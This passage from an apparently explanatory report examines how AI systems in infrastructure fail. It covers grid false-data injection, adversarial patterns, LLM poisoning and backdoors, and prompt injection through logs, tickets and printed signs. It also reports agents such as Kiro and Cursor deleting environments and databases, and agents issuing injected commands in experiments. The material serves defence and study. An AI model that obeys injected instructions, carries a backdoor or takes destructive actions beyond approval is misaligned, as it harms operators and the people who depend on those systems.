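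Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same thing can happen in a grid of any size. An attacker picks the error *c* to introduce into the estimate and adds *Hc* to the readings. Because the estimate is a linear function of the readings, it moves by exactly *c*. The new residual is:

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

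The two *Hc* terms cancel, so the false readings pass whenever the unaltered ones would have passed. In the toy example, *H* is a 1 for each meter and *c* is 20. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the false readings match a state the grid could be in.

This mathematics doesn't involve AI, but it matters here because a forecasting or dispatch model may use the estimate as an input. If the estimate is wrong, the model's plan would suit the estimated condition of the grid rather than its actual condition.

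### What an attacker would need

In simulations of a 300-bus grid, Liu and colleagues usually needed to control only 10 of its 1,122 meters to introduce a chosen error into one part of the grid's estimated state, though gaining access to the right ten is hard.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) set out the practical obstacles in a longer article with the same title. The attacker must know the grid's current configuration, which is normally available only inside well-protected control centres. The configuration changes often, so an attacker's information can go stale just as an operator's can. The attacker must also tamper with meters, many of them in guarded substations, or change their readings on the way to the control centre. Even then, experienced operators may notice that something is wrong.

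In Hoque and colleagues' simulations, attackers who knew part of the grid's layout were the easiest to detect, even easier than those who knew almost nothing about it, because they made large changes that did not fit together. An attacker with complete knowledge, however, could shift one voltage angle by four degrees without setting off any of the standard alarms, even under the more realistic equations that Liu and colleagues had left for later research.

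More recent work suggests that an attacker may not need to steal the configuration. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that attackers can construct stealthy false data from past measurements alone. Li and colleagues make a similar assumption but call their attack a worst case. They expect it to weaken if the attacker has few or inaccurate past measurements or can access only some of the meters, or if the grid has drifted since the measurements were taken.

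An intruder with that much access may also have simpler options. The attackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 operated the circuit breakers directly. False data would mainly appeal to an intruder who wanted to stay hidden or wanted the operators to take the harmful action themselves.

### What learned detectors catch

A detector's ability to catch an attack depends first on the data it receives. Hoque and colleagues tested a detector on real network traffic from grid control systems, giving it only information such as the timing and type of messages. It caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports and 87% of those that replayed old messages, but only 11% of those that changed a value inside a message. The detector did not receive the altered values, so a more powerful model could not have recovered them from the same data. It would also have raised about six false alarms in an eight-hour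 shift, which the researchers consider too many for a real control room.

They then simulated a 14-bus grid, where they could also give the detector physical measurements. With both kinds of data, it caught essentially all the attacks on message traffic and all the clumsy changes to readings. It caught only 6% of the stealthy attacks that added *Hc*, which is no better than chance because it also raised false alarms on about 6% of normal windows.

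Comparing successive estimates works better. One test in the study forecasts the next state and raises an alarm when the estimate departs from the forecast. It catches sudden changes, but an attacker can defeat it by introducing the error slowly enough for the forecast to adapt. Another test learns how the voltage angles across the grid normally move together as demand changes. A false shift in one angle breaks that pattern even if the attacker introduces it slowly.

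On the 14-bus grid, the pattern test caught all 50 attacks at every speed the researchers tried. On a 118-bus grid, it caught every attack that moved the angle by at least 0.05 degrees per step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it caught 48%, while the forecasting test caught 14%. Each simulated run on the larger grid lasted only 40 steps, so the slowest attacks had shifted the angle by less than a degree when it ended, and the pattern test might catch more of them if they continued. An attacker who coordinated changes at many buses to imitate normal behaviour would be harder to catch at any speed.

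Attackers can also search for a particular detector's weak points. When the researchers simulated such an attack, the share of false data that one learned detector caught fell to 26%. Training the detector on examples of these attacks raised the share to 53%.

Li and colleagues find that learned detectors cope well with medium and large manipulations but miss small ones that obey the laws of physics. Their own method prepares the measurements so that they keep their relationship to those laws, then looks for anomalies. It beat several standard detectors on simulated grids of 14 to 118 buses. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* proposes using the layout of the grid, arguing persuasively that the defender has no advantage if both sides learn only from the same measurements. In all three papers, physical knowledge of the grid helps the defender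 more than a larger model would. None of them tested its defence against stealthy false data on a working grid.

### Patterns, decoys and camouflage

An attacker can deceive a vision system by placing a misleading object in front of its camera, which firewalls and passwords can't prevent.

Camouflage hides an object by making it resemble its surroundings, while a decoy imitates something that is not there. Both are much older than AI and can deceive people too. *Adversarial patterns* are newer and exploit the features a model uses to recognise things, so a person may see an ordinary vehicle with odd stickers where the model detects no vehicle. A human check therefore helps more against adversarial patterns than against a good decoy, provided the person looks at the image itself and not just the model's list of detections.

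*Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, an article on military AI, reports that the US Army Research Laboratory used stickers on vehicles to stop AI from identifying them as military targets in urban and forest settings. It adds that such deception disrupts an attack most in its earliest stages, when forces are still trying to find a target and fix its position. If reconnaissance software misses a vehicle, people at later stages have no detection to check.

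Laboratory success rates are a poor guide to how commercial products behave. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published methods for making patterns that hide road signs from AI on four popular car models. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patterns against publicly available AI models. In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, the car recognised the sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for patterns tested on unfamiliar AI models.

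The two patterns that worked each hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. A low average success rate for attacks can therefore conceal a product that fails reliably. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 mph in a rooftop car park, so they left out most of the conditions that drivers meet.

One possible reason for the low success rate is that three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it, even if it had been visible for only a second. To hide a sign from such a car, a pattern must work throughout the approach, whereas a fake sign needs to work only once. But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car that missed the stop signs had it and the car without it recognised every sign.

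Several of the same researchers later tested drones that follow a person automatically, which some American police departments already use. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on an umbrella to make a drone come dangerously close to its target. Such drones typically judge distance by how large the person appears in the picture. The pattern makes the tracking software lock on to a smaller area, so the drone moves closer to compensate.

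When the researchers knew the tracking model, their best patterns brought the drone within half a metre in all seven trials against each of two models. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone by hand and moved it as its software would have. On recorded video, using a stricter measure, these patterns scored 53.6% against the models they were designed for and 4% against others. A simpler version scored 33.9% against the models it was designed for and 13.1% against others.

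Even so, the umbrellas deceived three consumer drones whose software the researchers had not seen, and some demonstrations ended with the drone captured or crashed. Feedback helps explain how weak patterns can have such strong effects. A small error brings the drone closer, which gives its camera a clearer view of the pattern and can lead to a larger error. A car that remembers the signs it has detected can be harder to fool, since one correct detection may be enough to defeat a pattern that hides a sign.

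One existing defence against the umbrella detected 61% of attacks with the original pattern, but under 3% after the researchers adapted the pattern to avoid it. Another detected 52% of the adapted attacks but also raised false alarms for 66% of ordinary umbrellas.

### False positioning signals

Drones, ships and dispatch systems often depend on satellite positioning, which an attacker can jam or spoof. *Jamming* drowns out the satellites' weak signals with noise, so the receiver loses its position or becomes unreliable. *Spoofing* replaces the signals with counterfeit ones, so the receiver calculates a precise but wrong position.

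Jamming can be dangerous, as the grounding of the MSC Antonia showed, but a receiver that has lost its signal can warn its user. Spoofing can be harder to notice, for the same reason as false data injection. A receiver works out its position from the signals of several satellites and can check whether they agree. This check will usually expose a single false signal, but a complete set of counterfeit signals can agree on the wrong place, just as the two meters agreed on 121.

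Software that uses a wrong position may work correctly and still cause harm. A dispatch system that sends the nearest ambulance could choose one that is actually across the city. An inspection drone could fly outside its permitted area while its own records show it on course, and investigators who relied on those records would find nothing wrong.

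## Corrupted models, injected instructions and invented facts

An AI system can give a dangerous output even when its input is accurate. Someone may have corrupted the model during training, the model may mistake a sentence in a document for an order, or it may make up a fact.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds or alters examples so that training produces the wrong weights. The surrounding program doesn't change, so a scan for malicious code finds nothing. If a system compares inputs with stored records, an attacker can simply alter the records, for example by attaching the wrong name to a face on a watchlist.

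Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse in general, which ordinary tests can reveal. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of the text used to train language models and compared each model with a clean twin. They measured *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The increase roughly followed a power law:

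Δ ≈ *Cε*ᵃ

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, *ε* is the poisoned share of the text, and *C* and *a* are numbers fitted to the results. The fitted value of *a* was not a whole number, whereas a smooth relationship would normally make it 2, so that halving the poisoned share would cut the increase in perplexity to a quarter. The value also changed with the model's size and the length of its training, so a developer can't simply extrapolate from a small model to a large one.

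A *backdoor* is harder to find. The attacker pairs a *trigger*, such as an odd phrase, with a harmful behaviour, and the model learns to produce that behaviour only when the trigger appears. The model passes ordinary tests because they don't contain the trigger. If the trigger appeared in one request in a million, a test of 10,000 typical requests would have about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, the tester would see a single failure in 10,000, which looks like ordinary error.

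In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether large models are hard to poison because they learn from so much text. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data, which suggested that they would be. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each model's training text. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

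The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. One likely reason is that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text. In tests on 300 passages, adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is enough to make the damage noticeable. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

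Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Using a hundred times more clean examples made little difference to a backdoor that got a model to comply with harmful requests. This matters to any organisation that fine-tunes a model on data from outside contractors, since a contractor could slip in poisoned examples.

The study has important limits. Gibberish is easy to spot, and a model with 13 billion weights is small by commercial standards. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive *post-training*, when developers turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into a developer's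 dataset, not writing enough of them.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a backdoor can survive post-training and make an agent issue an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1% of the original training text of three small models, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. When the path appeared, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of requests. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest.

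Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command. Those with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model, so a buyer could not have spotted the poisoning from the scores alone. The most effective poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical prose, which leaves filters little to detect.

An everyday trigger is especially worrying because the attacker doesn't have to deliver it. In a utility, the trigger might be the name of a substation, which staff would type themselves.

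However, this attack took far more than 250 documents, since a poisoned share of 0.1% is roughly 500,000. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger in a single training run, the agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests. The evidence therefore shows that a few hundred documents can make a model produce gibberish, but not yet that they can make an agent take dangerous actions.

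### The supply chain

An organisation can end up with a poisoned model even if it has never trained one. Thapa and colleagues define the *AI supply chain* as everything an AI system depends on, including its data, weights, software libraries, hardware, hosting and updates. It also includes *retrieval sources*, the documents that software looks up and adds to a model's input when someone asks a question, such as the manuals and tickets that the hypothetical grid assistant reads.

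Suppose a research group publishes an open model without knowing that poisoned training text has planted a backdoor in it. A software company fine-tunes the model on maintenance records and licenses it to a maker of control room software, which builds it into an assistant. A water company buys the assistant. It has a contract only with the last supplier and may never have heard of the research group. The assistant may still contain the backdoor, because later training on clean data doesn't necessarily remove it. Many operators can share one model, so other customers may receive the backdoor too.

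The water company might also have bought the assistant before the flawed model existed. The assistant's supplier could switch models in a routine update, or the company hosting the model could replace it with a newer version. Any tests from the time of purchase would then have been done on a product the water company no longer uses.

Such a fault can spread widely, as it has in conventional software. In 2025, attackers in the Shai-Hulud compromise altered a handful of widely used packages, which are reusable pieces of code. Routine updates then carried the malicious versions into as many as 25,000 projects, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Developers may not know they use such a package, because one package often brings in others.

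RUSI warns that organisations buying AI products can see little or nothing of the training data, the weights, or the services that update and host the model. By February 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face held more than 2.5 million public models. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 recorded attacks on AI systems. It found that 53.6% targeted weaknesses in the model, 35.2% in the data and 11.2% in the deployment, which is usually the only part a buyer controls.

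For ordinary software, a partial remedy is a *software bill of materials*, a list of every component in a product. Thapa and colleagues recommend a similar list for AI. Such a list would help a utility quickly check whether it uses a model known to be faulty, but it would not reveal an undiscovered backdoor. It would also go out of date whenever a supplier changed a component without telling its customers.

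### Instructions hidden in logs and tickets

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents as one stream of text. Developers train models to give rules and requests priority over the contents of documents, but this is a learned tendency and not a fixed barrier. *Prompt injection* exploits that weakness. An attack on an assistant that reads maintenance records could go like this:

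1. An attacker types an instruction into something that the organisation will record, such as a fault report or an online form that produces an error message.
2. The system saves the text in a ticket or log, as it should.
3. An engineer asks the assistant why a pump keeps shutting down.
4. The assistant's software finds the ticket and adds it to the model's input.
5. The model treats the attacker's sentence as part of its task. It recommends the action or, if it has the necessary tools, carries it out.

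The first four steps look like normal work, and the attacker doesn't need a stolen password.

Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested this kind of attack on eight models. Shah placed 32 malicious texts in realistic records from cloud computing systems and asked each model to investigate and fix a problem, with five attempts per text. The test software intercepted all commands that could change anything, so none ran. Llama 3.3 70B issued the injected command in 86.2% of attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8% and GPT-4o in 52.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 8.8% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

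Injected instructions worked best when they were disguised as routine language. GPT-4o resisted one blatant attempt to override its instructions all five times, but followed a command that cited a made-up company procedure all five times. Microsoft's filter caught only one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both caught the same texts when the surrounding log was removed.

Recognising an attack did not guarantee safe behaviour either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection in 71.9% of attempts but issued another dangerous command in 19.4%. In one case Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from the injected command and issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

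### Signs that robots read

Some robots and vehicles use *vision-language models*, which accept pictures as well as text. If the camera captures a sign, the model processes the words on it along with the rest of the picture. The model then writes a plan, and a conventional controller turns the plan into movement. If the plan follows the sign instead of the operator, the controller will still carry it out.

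Unlike adversarial patterns, these signs are readable to people, and they work only because the model can process language. An older vision system that detects only cars and pedestrians would not respond to them.

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. They asked three models to plan how a robot arm should put a fruit in the blue basket, while a printed note on the table gave a different instruction. Across 1,800 attempts per model, the notes succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A note reading only "Have a nice day!" caused no such errors.

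Notes that resembled general workplace labels never worked. Notes written to look like safety rules or system messages worked best, in 57% to 80% of attempts with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the wording of the operator's command. Both models were most vulnerable when the command spelled out the full sorting rule. The researchers think this gave the notes a rule to overwrite.

The models' written reasoning helps explain the difference between them. GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of attempts and obeyed it in 76.7% of those, which gives its overall rate of 27%. Qwen mentioned the note in 24.2% of attempts but obeyed it in only 20.7% of those, so it did better than GPT-4o mostly because it rejected instructions it had read.

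Covering all the text in the picture stopped every attack, but it would also stop a robot from reading a medicine label or finding the right warehouse shelf. The experiment used still photographs rather than a moving robot arm, and all three models are well behind today's best.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used software to search for signs with the most effective wording and appearance. Their success rates reached 81.8% against a driving model in simulation and more than 87% with a real robotic vehicle. Appearance mattered as well as wording. In one example, the driving model correctly stopped despite a sign telling it to proceed, but drove on when the researchers changed the sign's colours. The paper illustrates the danger with a police drone that abandons its search for a getaway car because somebody holds up a sign.

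### Invented facts

A language model can also state something false when nobody has attacked it. It generates text that is likely to follow its input, given its training. If it has no record of a valve's maximum pressure, it may still supply a typical figure because that is a likely continuation. A British police force's intelligence about a football match included an error of this kind from an AI assistant.

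Unlike a stale record, an invented fact was never true, and there is no original entry to correct. A model writes a made-up figure as fluently as a real one, so readers can't spot the error from the wording. Asking the question again sometimes exposes the error because the answer changes, but the model can also repeat the mistake.

Other systems will catch some invented facts. If an assistant makes up a valve number, the maintenance software should reject it if no such valve exists, but will probably accept it if the number belongs to a valve on another pipe.

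Requiring the assistant to consult and cite documents lets a person check each claim. But a model can also misuse a sound document. Shah's test included ten records without malicious text, some of which reported problems that staff had already fixed. With these records, Llama 3.3 70B issued a dangerous command in 22 of 50 attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in nine. None of the other six models did so more than twice. These counts are rough because the test identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns, but they support Shah's point that an agent that treats records as instructions is dangerous even without an attacker.

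### Permission to act

Suppose an assistant wrongly concludes that a pump's temperature alarm is too sensitive and that its limit should rise from 80°C to 95°C. The consequences depend on the assistant's permissions.

If the assistant can only draft text, the error appears in a report. An engineer would still have to act on the advice, and could check the pump's records first.

If the assistant can open a work order, the error takes up other people's time and looks more official. A technician may assume that an engineer has already approved the change. But somebody still has to go to the pump, and they may notice that it is running hot.

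If the assistant can change the setting, the new limit applies within seconds. Nobody visits the pump, and the alarm that would have revealed the overheating does not sound until the damage is worse.

In the formula for expected harm, each added permission raises the chance that an error reaches an action.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of limiting an agent's actions. The agents were simulated assistants for computer networks that could, among other things, read logs, open a ticket or change a configuration. The researchers ran three small open models through 80 scenarios with injected instructions (240 cases) and ten in which staff really had approved a change (30 cases).

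| Protection | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 82.5% | All 30 |
| **Warnings in the model's instructions** | 25.6% | All 30 |
| **A ban on configuration changes** | 5.0% | None |
| **An automatic check of approval records** | 0% | All 30 |

The ban made the assistant useless for approved changes. It also failed to prevent some unsafe actions, presumably because the assistant could still look up sensitive maps of the network. The automatic check compared each proposed change with a separate record of the approved device, change and time, so a ticket claiming that a manager had given permission had no effect. Fake approvals and similar tricks had fooled the unprotected assistants in 97.5% of cases. The check's perfect score is partly a result of the test's design, since the attackers could not alter the approval records.

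Telling a model not to act is a weaker safeguard than removing its ability to act. When Shah told the eight models to report their findings without fixing anything, seven issued the injected command in fewer than 2% of attempts, but Llama 3.3 70B issued it in 30%, which was possible because the tools were still available.

An assistant that can only write text can still cause harm. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on security logs containing injected text and found that its summaries were much more vulnerable than its classifications or advice. An attacker could use that weakness to keep an intrusion out of the summary a security team reads.

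In mid-December 2025, a customer system at Amazon's cloud division was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers allowed Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, to make changes, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Kiro's solution to a problem was to "delete and recreate the environment." The Decoder reported that the outage affected features customers use to manage their cloud costs, and Gizmodo reported that it was limited to one part of mainland China. The reports describe a loss of service and no physical harm.

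Amazon confirmed a brief disruption but blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI. According to Gizmodo, Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but the engineer working with it reportedly had broader permissions. The two accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to. With the usual approvals in place, somebody could have rejected the deletion before it happened.

The dispute over AI's role continued after later outages at Amazon. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents," but that the reference disappeared before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said only one of them involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

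An agent can do such damage very quickly. Mallett reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (April 2026) that the coding agent Cursor had erased a company's database in nine seconds. That harm was to data, but a supervisor would have had just as little time to step in if the agent had been closing valves.

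## Why human review often fails to catch the error

When an AI system is unreliable, the usual safeguard is a person who reviews its output. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish two common arrangements. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until someone approves. With a *human on the loop*, it acts by itself while someone watches and can step in. Either reviewer can lower the chance that an error leads to action, but only if they notice it.

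### Following a wrong output and missing a silent one

The CSET report *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. It can lead people to make errors of commission, such as stopping a passer-by whom the software has mistaken for a suspect, and errors of omission, such as leaving a failing pump running because the maintenance model did not flag it.

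An approval step helps only when the AI proposes something wrong, because reviewers have nothing to approve when it misses a problem. If it fails to flag a faulty pump, the fault will be found only if someone inspects the pump anyway. CISA and its partners warn that operators who depend on AI can miss critical safety information when the AI misses it.

People can also trust a machine too little. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject automated advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. A reviewer who rejected every output would never follow a wrong one, but would make the system useless. A fair test of a reviewer therefore has to count both the bad advice they accept and the good advice they reject.

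### The arithmetic of review

The number of errors that get past a reviewer is:

*wrong actions = outputs × error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses*

The table uses invented figures for one day's work.

| | Outputs | Error rate | Share missed | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 1,000 | 2% | 30% | 6 |
| **Volume triples and misses double** | 3,000 | 2% | 60% | 36 |
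| **Model improves and misses double** | 1,000 | 1% | 60% | 6 |

In the second row, three times as many outputs lead to six times as many wrong actions, although the model is equally accurate. The reviewer misses a larger share of the errors because they have less time for each decision. Over an eight-hour shift, 1,000 outputs leave about 29 seconds each, while 3,000 leave less than ten.

The third row shows how a better model can fail to make people safer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The doubling in the table is invented, but the direction is plausible. When 99 outputs in 100 are right, someone who approves everything is nearly always right too, and gets little practice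 at spotting errors.

The formula leaves out the harm of rejecting good outputs. At the starting point, 980 of the 1,000 outputs are correct, so a reviewer who wrongly rejected a tenth of those would block 98 sound decisions while preventing 14 bad ones. The formula also leaves out cases the system should have flagged but didn't, because they are not among its outputs.

An organisation could estimate its reviewers' miss rate by mixing known errors into the AI outputs they check and counting how many they catch. Requiring a person to approve every action does not by itself show how many errors get through.

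### Experiments on following AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in national security decisions. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the shape of its wings and tail.

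Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

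Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with people's background in AI, a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background switched after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

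These percentages measure reliance, which is not always a mistake, since changing an answer could also correct an error. The participants also did little better than guessing in the five practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers when guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those trials include some where the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.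 These are closer measures of the "share missed" in the formula.

The cadets seemed no better at accepting good advice, rejecting it in 44.4% of trials, against 45.1% for the comparison group. However, these figures may overstate how often participants rejected good advice. The paper describes counting trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but it counts 516 for the cadets, who should have had only about 524 easier rounds with any AI advice. Some participants counted as rejecting correct advice may therefore have agreed with it from the start.

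The experiment can't show why the cadets followed bad advice less often. They had military training and knew more about AI, but they were also better at recognising aircraft, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the comparison group. They still followed bad advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. The researchers think training probably helped but say they cannot prove it.

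Professionals doing familiar work may be less prone to automation bias than these surveys suggest. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found that AI improved their performance overall and that automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. The pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were right.

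*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine also did this, and they found much weaker evidence of bias.

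Expertise won't help much if a reviewer has little reason to look closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. An expert who can approve an output with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it faces a similar temptation to approve.

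### Alarms, boredom and lost skill

Most of these experiments are short, while an operator may watch the same screen for years. *Alarm fatigue* develops when so many alarms are false or unimportant that people stop responding to them properly. Running around the clock, the grid attack detector that Hoque and colleagues tested would have raised about 540 false alarms a month. If it also detected one real attack that month, an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 540 times out of 541.

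CISA and its partners add that false alarms can distract operators and lead them to make further mistakes. In Thapa and colleagues' hypothetical grid emergency, the operator accepts the assistant's unsafe advice partly because of alert fatigue.

Better alarm design may help, although the evidence is thin. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, asked 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three emergencies. One group had an ordinary alarm system, and another had a system that put the important alarms first. In the two emergencies with few alarms, the groups made errors at similar rates. In the third, when a reactor was at risk of overheating and alarms flooded the screen, the group with prioritised alarms made significantly fewer errors.

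That result is less certain than it looks. The two groups had only 45 people in total after exclusions, and one or two of the 31 statistical comparisons would probably appear significant by chance.

Operator boredom is hard to prevent through design. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on the Patriot air defence system. After Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, a general asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answers that people are very bad at this and that organisations should not expect it of them. An operator who has not been following events must first work out what is happening, which takes up time needed for the decision.

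Over time, people can also lose the skill to take over. The Military Times opinion piece *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that someone whose only job is to approve a machine's actions will eventually be unable to supervise it. Aviation offers some evidence. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, inconsistent speed readings caused the autopilot to switch off, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to recognise the stall. Later analyses raised concerns that automation had weakened pilots' flying skills.

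Automation has also made flying much safer, but the more reliable it is, the fewer chances pilots have to practise without it. Simulators can replace some of that experience, but Hawley warns that they prepare people least well for extreme situations, when human skill matters most.

The same loss of skill could make a manual fallback useless in a utility or a dispatch centre. Bucks County's dispatchers could work with pen and paper because they still knew how to do the job without the software. Staff who had only ever approved a computer's choice of ambulance might struggle to choose one themselves.

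### When the reviewer relies on the same bad data

Even an alert and skilled reviewer can miss an error if they rely on the same data as the software. Suppose software recommends re-energising a power line because the network map shows that nobody is working on it. An engineer checks the same map and approves. If the map is out of date, the engineer repeats the software's mistake. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault defeats several protections that were supposed to fail independently.

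The same can happen to a police officer who confirms that a face matches a watchlist photo but cannot see that the entry should have expired. It can also happen to an analyst who checks a target from Maven against the same intelligence record that produced it, a possibility that matters for the strike at Minab.

In the UK Post Office scandal, which did not involve AI, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that people accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that these were wrong, even though this meant believing that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

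AI advice can work well when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with child protection workers in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Every weekday, teams of about five people decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years.

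The trial covered 4,681 children. Children whose cases came with a score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, also fell slightly. The total number of investigations did not rise, so the improvement seems to have come from better choices about which families to visit.

The model based its score mainly on a family's past contact with child protection services. It had no access to the new allegation, which the team read aloud before anyone looked up the score. A family with a long history might get a high score even if the new report did not describe abuse, while a family with no history might need an urgent visit. The workers' training included examples of both, and they did not follow the scores mechanically. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score did better than the score alone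 would have.

Hospital visits are an indirect measure of abuse, and the fall in the harm index was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The workers also had time to discuss each family, which control room staff would not have in an emergency. Still, the study tested AI advice in real decisions with serious consequences, and the advice helped.

### Patriot and Aegis

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks and shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise it to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

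In the first case, the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Commanders responded by adding a human check. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

The F-18 was shot down under this new rule. Radar interference had created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the launched missile's sensor detected the F-18 instead.

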